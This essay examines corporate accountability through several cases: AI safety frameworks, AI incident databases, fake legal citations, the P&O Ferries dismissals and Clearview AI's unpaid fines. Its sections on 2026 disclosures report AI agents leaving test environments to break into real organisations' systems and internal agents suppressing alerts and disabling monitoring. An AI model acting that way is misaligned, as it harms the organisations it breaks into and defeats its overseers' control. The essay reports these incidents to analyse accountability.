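A cautious company may make fewer promises once breaking them has legal consequences. Suppose a company believes it has an 80% chance of reaching an ambitious safety target. Announcing the target would bring it goodwill worth 5, but missing the target after announcing it would bring a penalty of 40. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is more than the goodwill is worth, so the company keeps quiet, although it intended to try and would probably have succeeded. A company that never meant to reach the target would keep quiet too, but the public loses less from that silence because the promise would have been misleading.

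OpenAI's legal framework reads as if the company thinks this way. OpenAI wrote it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and qualified many of its promises, saying for instance that it "may" ask outside experts for advice. Some promises are firmer where the law demands more. For models covered by the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its risk reports when it has good reason to think the case for a model's safety no longer holds. If it finds that it has not followed the EU's code of practice, it will write a plan to fix that, but it makes no matching promise for California.

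Legal penalties cannot be the main reason companies weakened their safety promises, because they were already doing so when breaking those promises carried no legal penalty. OpenAI's clause about rivals dates from April 2025, five months before California passed SB 53. Anthropic's timing looks suspicious, since it turned firm commitments into public goals less than two months after the law took effect. But its stated reasons were competitors, politics and the difficulty of testing, and a separate legal document already covered its duties under SB 53. Companies also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which is further evidence that penalties weren't the main cause, though the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that these frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and numerical thresholds.

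The worry is most realistic in the dispute over OpenAI's tiers. If California penalised OpenAI for not publishing them, the company could start publishing them or delete them from its framework. Its own rules require it to publish an important change within 30 days and give a reason, so the deletion would be embarrassing. But a company that does not mind a day of bad headlines could delete them anyway, and after that it could no longer be penalised under SB 53 for leaving them out.

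Legislators can prevent that by deciding some of the frameworks' content themselves. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework. A stricter version could also require an assessment of loss of control, in a fixed format, with every major release, and could let companies announce more ambitious goals without penalty if they clearly label them as goals. The requirements could draw on existing practices. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored companies' frameworks and found that one combining the best practices already in use across the industry would get 51%, almost three times the median.

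## AI incident databases and the 2026 agent break-ins

Incident databases record AI failures that have already happened, usually with the name of the company involved. Three large ones are open to the public: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

### How the databases work

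Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, but a few people do most of the work. Two editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, handle the submissions. The database lists 902 new incidents contributed by Atherton and 156 by all anonymous contributors combined.

Editors at the AI Incident Database count an event as an incident if someone alleges that an AI system helped to cause harm or nearly did. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives an example of a near miss in which a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually isn't a near miss, because a built-in safeguard worked. Editors check that a source supports each entry but do not investigate whether the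 source is right, so many entry titles contain "allegedly" or "reportedly".

AIAAIC began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It accepts reports from anyone who gives a real name and links to trustworthy coverage. The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could have (hazards). The OECD does not verify the articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

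| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds cases | Anyone, though editors add most | Anyone who gives a real name | Software that reads the news |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Incidents and controversies | Harm, and hazards that could lead to it |
| Who checks | Editors | Reviewers | Language models |
| What a named company must do | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

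By mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,828. The OECD's monitor listed about 18,100 entries in early October, but many of those are hazards or overlap with other records. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) removed hazards and duplicates from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The first two databases supplied 2,872 of these, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor.

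None of these totals measures how often AI causes harm. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the cluster exists partly because he chose to search Kosovo's local news. A company could likewise rank higher on the list because an editor took an interest in it.

A company in any of these databases can ignore its entry. Editors may record how it responded, but they can't demand an explanation or a fix. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted the responses that news articles described after thousands of incidents. They started with an existing list of safety measures and had to add a category for avoidance and denial. They did not check whether companies took the steps they announced, or whether those steps stopped the problem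 from recurring.

### Learning without shame

An incident database can help engineers avoid repeating another company's mistake, and it can embarrass that company. Engineers need to know what failed and why, but they usually don't need the company's name. An entry that names the company can embarrass it just as well without explaining the cause.

The AI Incident Database takes aviation as its model for learning. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the database's organisers partly credit the industry's habit of examining its own failures. Much of that examination is confidential. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports don't go to the regulator that could punish the people who file them, and NASA staff remove identifying details before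 sharing the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

If NASA published the names, a pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway would have good reason to say nothing, and other pilots would not hear about the confusing lights that caused the mistake. Public shaming would stop the most useful reports, because near misses often leave no evidence except the memories of the people involved. Aviation can keep the names secret because government investigators examine crashes separately and publish what they find, including the airline's name.

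AI incident databases name the companies involved but often don't explain what caused the failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares the main collections and finds that none requires an explanation of how an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, failed. Most entries come from news stories, and companies keep the detailed records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that when only the developer can see those records, outsiders can neither analyse the failure nor hold the developer to account. Confidential reporting to an independent body would help with analysis but not accountability.

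### Court filings with invented citations

Publicity has not stopped lawyers from citing cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a US court penalised two lawyers and their firm over a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. The story spread around the world, and the software developer Simon Willison hoped at the time that it would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

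The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases. His standard of proof is higher than that of the general databases, because a court must normally have found or implied that someone relied on invented material. That person is often a lawyer but can be a litigant representing themselves.

| Date | Cases in Charlotin's database |
|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 |
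| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The total can only rise, so the rate of new cases is more informative. Charlotin added just over 30 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. He added roughly 140 a month between April and October 2026. Vaquill (2026) reports the October total, of which 1,492 cases were in the United States.

Some of this growth must come from lawyers using AI more and judges checking citations more carefully. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without including invented material, so the error rate may even have fallen. Several years of publicity did not stop the practice, but the figures can't show how much worse it would have been without that publicity, because there is no comparison group of lawyers who never heard about the earlier cases.

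These lawyers face penalties as well as embarrassment. In March 2026 a US appeals court fined two lawyers $30,000 over briefs with fake citations and said they had "sullied the reputation of our bar", according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a more lenient judge, who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer's credibility may be "in tatters" but the client may still win if the rest of the argument is sound.

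Carelessness explains this record better than defiance. Inventing a case on purpose would be foolish, since the lawyer gains only a little time and the other side can look the case up in minutes. AI tools also make the error easy. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17% to 33% for some commercial legal research tools. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious law firms, had a great deal to lose, yet it reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors in April 2026.

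As warnings accumulate, carelessness becomes a less believable explanation. The judge in AFP's account wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", and a lawyer who knows them and still does not check is risking the client's case. The best evidence of shamelessness would be lawyers who did it again after a court had punished them, but the total does not show how many did.

Most people who submit a fake citation probably don't expect to end up in Charlotin's database, so making the database more embarrassing would do little to stop them. A check at filing would do more. One US state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and that their citations are accurate. Court software could automatically check whether the authorities exist, but it would have difficulty detecting when a real case does not support the argument.

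### What the AI companies disclosed

In the summer of 2026 AI companies began to report incidents of their own. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems and encourages other AI companies to do similar searches. The environment used to test Claude should not have been connected to the internet, an error that Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

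CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed its Gemini model got into three companies' systems.

| When it became public | Whose model | Who found or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic, three cases | Anthropic, after searching its records |
| 4 August | Anthropic | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, from its own test |
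| August | Meta | Meta confirmed it |
| September | Google, three companies | Google confirmed it |
| September | Anthropic, a fourth case | Anthropic, while preparing records for an outside investigator |
| November | Not named | Epoch AI, the target |

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a good deal, but outsiders added important facts. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. The British institute's case differed from the others because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. The model then took actions that nobody had authorised.

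Anthropic's fourth case shows how hard it can be for a company to detect break-ins even when it is looking for them. The break-in happened in January 2026. In July, Anthropic searched its records with an AI agent, which missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found those tests in August while gathering records to share with METR, and might not have found them if it hadn't had to satisfy an outside organization.

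The problem continued after the disclosures. In late October, AI agents in tests run by the company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch published an account, which became incident 1,828 in the AI Incident Database. Epoch did not name the models or their developers because it had not verified which ones were involved. Trajectory Labs was not among the companies that disclosed incidents in the summer, so this is weak evidence about whether those companies improved. But the earlier incidents had been in the headlines for three months, so anyone running such tests had been warned.

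### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI has faced the clearest consequences so far. California has sued the company, seeking penalties, court orders and any profits it made from its allegedly risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community. Attorney General Bonta says the break-in was "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

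OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

The state has used some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Bonta cites OpenAI's statement in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a research report a month later on how more capable models are harder to supervise. Company lawyers might well respond to the complaint by advising their companies to publish less.

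But the state also accuses OpenAI of hiding information. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, a few dozen redacted messages and "self-serving blog posts". If a court accepts this, OpenAI will have hurt its case by admitting to the incident everyone knew about while holding back the others. These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

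### Whether a fast confession is cheaper

A company that discovers an incident can confess or keep quiet. Suppose confessing costs it c, and being exposed by somebody else would cost h. With p again as the chance of exposure, a company that considers only its own losses confesses when

c < p × h

With invented figures of h = 20 and c = 6, a company does better to confess if the chance of exposure, p, is above 30%. OpenAI's announcement probably raised p for its competitors, because it gave journalists and investigators a reason to look for similar cases. It probably also lowered c, because a second confession is less shocking than the first. If c fell to 4, confessing would be the better choice whenever p was above 20%. The disclosures that followed therefore make sense even if none of the companies felt any remorse, though Anthropic's wish to warn others may also have been genuine.

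Lawsuits make confession less attractive. If a confession also gives a prosecutor evidence that raises c from 6 to 16, confessing is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above 80%.

There are some signs that admitting to Claude's break-ins did Anthropic little harm. Anthropic reported more break-ins than OpenAI did, yet California sued only OpenAI. Some observers took Anthropic's post as advertising. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes analyst Chirag Mehta's mock version of the message: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." A model that can break into a company might impress customers who want a powerful one, which would offset some of the damage to Anthropic's reputation.

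The comparison between the two companies is an unfair test, however, because Anthropic spoke second and its models had reached the internet through a setup error, whereas OpenAI's had escaped from isolation. The state also had a specific complaint about OpenAI's answers to subpoenas. Neither company has published figures that would show whether customers left. OpenAI released its next flagship model in September, and Anthropic was preparing to go public in the autumn, so neither seems to have suffered a commercial disaster.

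Letting companies admit to incidents with little penalty helps other companies learn, but it can also weaken the reason to prevent incidents. If apologising after a break-in is less of a burden than isolating tests properly, a company that cares only about its own interests will skip the isolation and apologise if it has to. Aviation deals with this by protecting honest mistakes but not deliberate ones. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for a company that reports quickly and completely, and withdraw the reduction if the same failure happens again.

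### What the law makes companies report

SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from California's public-records rules. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymous annual summary of the combined cases, so readers won't learn which company reported what.

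The definition is narrow enough that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might fall outside it. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that its agents' conduct met neither description. It told the public anyway, which suggests that in this case concern for its reputation prompted a disclosure that the reporting law might not have required.

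In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. As Allmendinger and colleagues point out, they don't have to tell the public. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office. A draft of the EU's code of practice asked them to include the chain of events and the root cause, which news-based databases lack.

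Companies listed on US stock markets must describe their important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and can face legal action if they mislead investors. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to filings that the companies involved made before and after each incident. They checked whether the filings mentioned that type of risk, not the incident itself.

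| Result | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Company disclosed the type of risk before and after | 44.5% |
| Disclosed it only afterwards | 5.2% |
| Disclosed it only beforehand | 0.4% |
| Never disclosed it | 50.0% |

Incidents rarely changed what companies wrote in their filings. In 1,049 cases, the company had not mentioned the type of risk before the incident, and it did so afterwards in only 99 (9%). Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or elections. The legal test for disclosure is what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a company can leave out a harm that costs it nothing.

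Compulsory disclosure can improve safety when the law specifies which facts companies must disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study which found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their own safety records in financial filings. They also cite research on general warnings about cyberattacks, which any company can make. These warnings became a poorer guide to later breaches after official guidance in 2011 led firms to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it.

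SB 53 and the EU's rules therefore resemble aviation's confidential reporting more than its public crash investigations. Regulators may learn a lot from the reports, and companies have less reason to hide details than they would if every report were made public. But neither law provides for an independent investigator to examine serious AI incidents and publish the cause and the company's name.

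## The ferry company that told Parliament it had chosen to break the law

P&O Ferries' chief executive told Parliament what the company had done, so investigators had little left to uncover. P&O Ferries carries passengers and lorries between Britain and nearby countries, and belongs to DP World, a ports company based in Dubai. On 17 March 2022 it dismissed 786 seafarers, most of them British, and replaced them with cheaper agency crew. British law requires an employer planning redundancies on that scale to consult the trade unions first, and P&O did not consult them.

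About half the seafarers were on board that day and heard the news in person, with a private security firm present. P&O invited the others, who were at home, to a scripted video call. The company says the call was live, while the seafarers' union RMT (2026) calls it a pre-recorded message.

A week later the chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, appeared before two committees of MPs. One chair asked whether he was out of his depth or "just a shameless criminal". Hebblethwaite began by apologising to the seafarers and their families. According to the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2022), he then said there was "absolutely no doubt" that the law required P&O to consult the unions, and added: "We chose not to do so." When an MP asked whether he would change anything with hindsight, he replied: "I would make this decision again, I'm afraid."

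He said P&O would otherwise have closed, with the loss of about 3,000 jobs. He believed no union could have accepted the new crewing arrangements, so consultation would have been "a sham". But the law required P&O to consult the unions, not to get their agreement, and P&O had consulted them over redundancies earlier in the pandemic.

Hebblethwaite also gave a more practical reason, that the plan could not have worked without secrecy. Two years later, he told MPs that the danger was strikes. The employers in Johnson's OSHA study made their workplaces safer because they feared what informed workers might do, but P&O kept its workers uninformed until they had lost their leverage.

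### What it cost to skip consultation

According to P&O's published figures, the dismissed seafarers earned £36,000 a year on average, or about £28.3 million between them. Hebblethwaite said the new crewing model cost about half as much as the old one.

| Item | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the seafarers | £36.5m | P&O; about £46,500 each |
| Whole restructuring, with lawyers and consultants | £47.4m | P&O's 2022 accounts |
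| Saving on crew pay | about £14m a year | Half of £28.3m |
| Maximum award for failing to consult | about £7m | 90 days' pay for all 786 |
| Cost of consulting the unions | £309m | P&O's own estimate |

At £14 million a year, P&O would recover the £47.4 million in a little over three years. Newsio's *P&O spent £47m sacking and replacing 786 mainly British seafarers in 2022* (2024) reports that the restructuring cut the wage bill in the accounts by £21.3 million, which would mean a faster recovery. But the dismissed crew would have earned about £22 million between 17 March and the end of 2022, so the £21.3 million may just be their pay leaving the payroll. If P&O recorded its payments to the crewing agency elsewhere in the accounts, the real saving was smaller.

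If an employer failed to consult, an employment tribunal could order it to pay each worker up to 90 days' wages. P&O's severance offers already covered this amount, and workers who accepted gave up the right to sue. The law therefore added almost nothing to what P&O had already decided to pay.

The £309 million estimate appears in City AM's *P&O found staff consultations would cost it £309m before sudden sackings*. Hebblethwaite later told MPs that consultation would have caused industrial action costing £317 million. P&O had a strong incentive to choose a high number, but the estimate would have to be more than 40 times too high before a £7 million award outweighed it. In the compliance inequality, g was far larger than L, even though everyone was certain to find out.

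P&O's claim that it might have failed is credible, since it lost £374.5 million before tax in 2021 and had breached its loan terms. It is harder to believe that cheaper crews saved it, because a saving of £14 million is less than 4% of that loss. P&O still lost £249 million in 2022 and depended on £365 million in loans from DP World. Hebblethwaite may have meant that DP World would not keep lending to a company with higher crew costs than its competitors. DP World's representative told MPs that no business could sustain such losses forever, and that the new crewing model was the only alternative to liquidation or something similar.

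### Who punished P&O

Politicians from every party condemned the dismissals. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, and his transport secretary, Grant Shapps, called for Hebblethwaite's resignation (McCulloch, 2022, *Insolvency Service will not bring criminal proceedings over P&O Ferries sackings*). But only DP World could remove him, and its representative had told the committees that he could not imagine doing so.

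Some customers did leave. Hebblethwaite admitted within a week that people were cancelling bookings. Leaked company slides, reported in ITV News' *P&O Ferries struggles to win back customers* (2022), showed that P&O carried 3,022 freight vehicles between Dover and Calais in one week of May, 87.7% fewer than it had budgeted. That figure exaggerates the boycott because P&O had only two ships running on the route while new crews trained and inspectors carried out safety checks. The Liverpool–Dublin route is a better guide because its freight service had been fully operational for weeks. Traffic there was 19% below budget.

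Much of P&O's business on the Channel came back. The company said it carried 45% of ferry passengers between Dover and France in the first three months of 2023, more than any competitor (STV News, 2023, *P&O Ferries 'confident' of avoiding fine after sacking 800 workers*). Its Dover–Calais freight that summer was 71% higher than a year earlier, although the comparison is with the months straight after the dismissals (Lewis, 2023, *P&O Ferries sees summer surge*).

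P&O carried about 4.4 million passengers in 2024, according to Ferry Shipping News' *P&O Ferries Published Its 2024 Results*, down from 8.4 million in 2018. The pandemic, Brexit and a cheaper competitor all came in between. Crew Mirror's *Competition from budget operators causes decline in P&O Ferries' market dominance* reports that P&O's share of freight capacity between Kent and northern France fell from two-thirds to 34% after DP World bought it in 2019, while Irish Ferries gained up to 23%. Nobody has separated the effect of the dismissals from these other causes. If customers left for lower prices, public anger about low pay would not have brought them back.

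Hebblethwaite kept his job for more than three years. In April 2023 he received a £183,000 bonus on top of his £325,000 salary, and told MPs he had "reflected on" whether to accept it. He resigned in August 2025 to spend more time on family matters, according to the BBC's *P&O Ferries boss who sacked 800 staff quits*, and the company thanked him for his contributions.

Other people were less forgiving. In 2024 the rugby league club Hull Kingston Rovers dropped a sponsorship deal with P&O within days of agreeing to it, after an outcry in the city. P&O probably lost some goodwill in Hull, but the club was turning down P&O's money rather than withholding its own.

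The British government had more leverage but also something to lose. In October 2024 Sky News revealed that DP World had considered withdrawing a £1 billion investment in its port at London Gateway after Louise Haigh, the transport secretary, criticised P&O. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, rebuked Haigh (Goodley, 2024, *Debt-stricken P&O Ferries spent £47m on mass sackings in 2022*), and her criticism did more harm to her than to the company.

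### Why the admission did not lead to a prosecution

The government asked the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, whether P&O had committed a crime. In August 2022 the agency decided not to prosecute because an independent lawyer saw "no realistic prospect of a conviction". The Insolvency Service's *P&O Ferries* (2022) identifies the alleged offence as failing to notify the authorities of the redundancies. Hebblethwaite had admitted a different breach, failing to consult the unions, for which the remedy was compensation.

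A change in the law probably protected P&O from the criminal charge, though the Insolvency Service did not publish its detailed reasoning. Since 2018, employers had not had to notify the British government of redundancies on ships registered overseas (Law Gazette, 2022), and the dismissed seafarers worked on such ships. P&O instead had to notify the countries where the ships were registered. It wrote to Cyprus, the Bahamas and Bermuda on the day of the dismissals. One committee chair said this was weeks too late, but Hebblethwaite denied any breach.

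The agency also opened a civil investigation in April 2022. P&O's directors were so confident of the result that they set aside no money for a penalty. In October 2024 the agency's chief executive told Haigh (2024) that investigators were still finalising the evidence and would then seek further legal advice. The case remained unresolved in January 2026, according to RMT, which says such investigations usually take a little over six months.

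By then Hebblethwaite had changed his account. In May 2024 he told another committee that leading lawyers had advised P&O that the decision was legal, because the law recognises that consultation is sometimes impossible. The House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2024) also records him saying that "we will never make that decision again", and that reports of his earlier answer lacked context. The 2022 transcript of that answer is clear enough. In March 2022 P&O fitted the definition of a shameless actor, since it conceded the facts and kept using the new crews despite the outcry. Two years later it denied breaking the law, which was also the safer position while a civil investigation was open.

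### The laws that changed

The dismissals led to changes in the law that also applied to P&O's competitors. LBC reported that public and political outrage had prompted the government to legislate. The Seafarers' Wages Act 2023 covers ships that call at British ports at least 120 times a year. Their operators must pay crews at least the equivalent of the national minimum wage for work in British waters. The requirement took effect in December 2024.

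France also introduced a minimum wage for ferry crews, which Hebblethwaite's questioners put at £9.95 an hour, and limited them to 14 consecutive days at sea, followed by equal time ashore. P&O's lowest rate in May 2024 was £4.87 an hour, including guaranteed overtime, bonus and holiday pay. Shippax's *P&O Ferries reported increased losses in 2024* forecast that the British and French rules would raise P&O's costs.

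Hebblethwaite did not object to the new wage rules. He said P&O would comply and had only ever wanted "a level playing field". This is plausible, since a ferry company that raises pay alone may lose business to cheaper competitors, but this is much less likely if they must all raise pay together. The wage laws therefore did little to punish P&O for the dismissals, because companies that had dismissed nobody face the same rules.

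The Employment Rights Act 2025 addresses the dismissals more directly. Since 6 April 2026, tribunals have been able to award up to 180 days' pay for failure to consult, twice the old maximum. The UK government's *Factsheet* says this will deter "unscrupulous employers" from deliberately avoiding consultation. For P&O's seafarers, the maximum would have been about £17,750 each, or £14 million in total.

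Doubling the maximum award would not have changed P&O's decision if the company's own estimate was roughly right. To match £309 million, the award would have to be about £393,000 per seafarer, or almost eleven years' pay. The doubled maximum is more likely to deter employers with less to gain. A court order stopping the dismissals would have protected P&O's crew better, because the company could not have avoided it by paying compensation.

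The Act also closes the gap in the notification rules for foreign-registered ships that call regularly at British ports. CMS's *Employment Rights Act tracker* describes another provision, which makes it automatically unfair to dismiss employees to impose certain changes to their contracts, a practice known as fire and rehire. From 2027, employers will have to consult over a wider range of redundancies. The government is introducing these reforms in stages, so the law in late 2026 is stronger than it was in 2022 but still incomplete.

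Hebblethwaite's candour probably helped the reformers. If he had denied everything in March 2022, MPs might have spent months arguing about what had happened. Instead, he showed them that as an employer you could "buy your way out of following UK law", as the Conservative MP Paul Howell put it. An admission can therefore lead to a better law while the person who makes it keeps his job and bonus. The benefits go mainly to later workers, including the agency crews who replaced the 786.

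### Deceived customers and injured strangers

Companies sometimes lose far more from exposure than P&O seems to have. The economist Jonathan Karpoff and his co-authors have used share prices to study when this happens. If a company's value falls by $100 million on news of its misconduct, and investors expect fines and legal costs of $30 million, some of the other $70 million may be lost reputation, meaning the income investors expect the company to lose as customers leave, suppliers demand stricter terms and lenders charge more.

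In *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin applied this method to 585 US companies that regulators had accused of misreporting their finances. They also subtracted the part of each fall that corrected a share price inflated by the false accounts. Lost reputation made up 66.6% of the total fall and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. Of every $100 lost, that leaves roughly $9 for legal penalties and $24 for the correction.

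The results for pollution were very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies' market value fell after news of a violation, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. According to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the study examined 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured share prices over the two days around the first press report. It had figures for the fines in only 148 cases. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, then applied it to more recent cases, and again found no significant reputational loss on average.

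| | False accounts | Pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Investors, who deal with the company | Mostly outsiders |
| Reputational loss | More than 7.5 times the legal penalty | Not significant on average |
| What supplies most of the deterrent | Investors, customers and suppliers | Fines and other legal costs |

The likely explanation is that investors have leverage over a company that deceives them, because they can demand a higher return. Its customers may also wonder what else it has lied about, whereas a polluter's customers may be sorry about a dirty river but still trust the product.

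These estimates can be wrong because the researchers count any loss they can't attribute to something else as reputational. If investors expect a larger fine than the company eventually pays, the difference looks like lost reputation. The pollution studies also report averages, so some polluters may have lost a great deal. But the gap between 7.5 times the penalty and roughly nothing is too large for small errors to explain.

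P&O falls between the two groups. Its seafarers were not outsiders, and workers who see an employer treat staff badly can normally demand more pay or go elsewhere. P&O avoided this by recruiting crew through an agency from countries including India, the Philippines and Malaysia, so once the dismissals were complete it no longer needed the people it had harmed. Hebblethwaite said the agency had no trouble finding or keeping crew.

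Karpoff's results suggest that AI companies will lose most when they deceive people they do business with. A developer that exaggerates its product's accuracy to hospitals could lose their business and that of other customers who hear about it. But suppose an employer buys software that wrongly rejects job applicants. The applicants are not the developer's customers, and the employer may never notice the good candidates it missed. Publicity will probably cost the developer little unless the applicants can sue, or a regulator can make the employer or the developer pay.

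AI companies may be more exposed than polluters in one respect. Leading developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care about harm to strangers and could easily find work elsewhere. P&O could replace its crews in a day, but an AI company could not replace its best researchers so quickly. If those researchers are willing to leave, they can put pressure on the company on behalf of people who have no leverage themselves.

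## Clearview AI and its unpaid fines

Almost none of the people in Clearview AI's database are its customers, so the people it upsets cannot hurt it by leaving. The New York company collects photographs of faces from public websites and sells police the ability to search them. Its software turns each face into a facial vector, a list of numbers describing the face's geometry. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back pictures with similar vectors and links to the pages they came from. According to *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, a search can reveal a person's identity, relationships, politics and religion.

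Few people had heard of Clearview before January 2020, when the New York Times published "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It", as Vlačihová recounts in *60 miliard tváří*. Twitter, Google and Facebook demanded that Clearview stop collecting pictures from their sites. Clearview answered that the pictures were public and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave it a right to use them. It also relied on the First Amendment in court, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*. Vlačihová lists Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube among the sites Clearview draws on, so the demands seem to have achieved little.

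Microsoft and IBM could fix the errors that auditors found in their face-analysis products and keep selling them. Clearview's critics object to the collection of people's photos itself, and Clearview has no product without it. The term g in the compliance inequality is therefore most of the value of the business.

### Six fines and a growing database

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), bans most processing of biometric data unless the person consents or another listed exception applies. In May 2021, campaign groups including noyb and Privacy International filed complaints against Clearview in five countries, according to noyb's *€ 20 Mio Fine for Clearview AI in Italy* (2022). Regulators in four EU countries and Britain later fined the company.

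| Decision | Country | Fine | Other orders | What happened to the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Italy | €20m | Stop processing Italian residents' biometric data and delete it | Ignored, according to noyb |
| May 2022 | United Kingdom | £7.5m | Enforcement notice | Under appeal |
| 2022 | Greece | €20m | Stop processing and delete | The regulator could not deliver its decision |
| October 2022 | France | €20m | Stop collecting without a legal basis, and delete | Unpaid in May 2023 |
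| April 2023 | France | €5.2m | None | Unpaid in May 2023 |
| May 2024 | Netherlands | €30.5m | Four orders to end the violations | Unpaid in mid-2025 |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million. France imposed its second fine because Clearview sent no proof within two months that it had obeyed the first decision, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). In May 2023, a spokesperson for the French regulator told TechCrunch that Clearview had paid none of its penalties. The Dutch regulator can impose up to €5.1 million more if Clearview disobeys its orders. The evidence that the Dutch fine is unpaid is weaker, since it comes from an August 2025 update to a company blog post, Werner's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (2024). But noyb also wrote in October 2025 that EU regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

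In May 2023, Austria's regulator found that Clearview had broken the law and ordered it to erase one complainant's data and name a representative in the EU, but did not fine it, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023).

Clearview's database kept growing throughout.

| Date | Reported size |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | More than 3 billion |
| March 2022 | More than 10 billion images |
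| May 2022 | 20 billion images |
| May 2023 | Over 30 billion images |
| May 2025 | Over 60 billion images |

Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021) gives the earliest figure as a number of people, but the figure is presumably a count of images. Many of the later figures came from Clearview, which has a commercial reason to quote large ones. Even so, the database seems to have grown about sixfold in the three years after the Italian fine. It fell short of the goal Clearview had in early 2022, which was to reach 100 billion images within a year.

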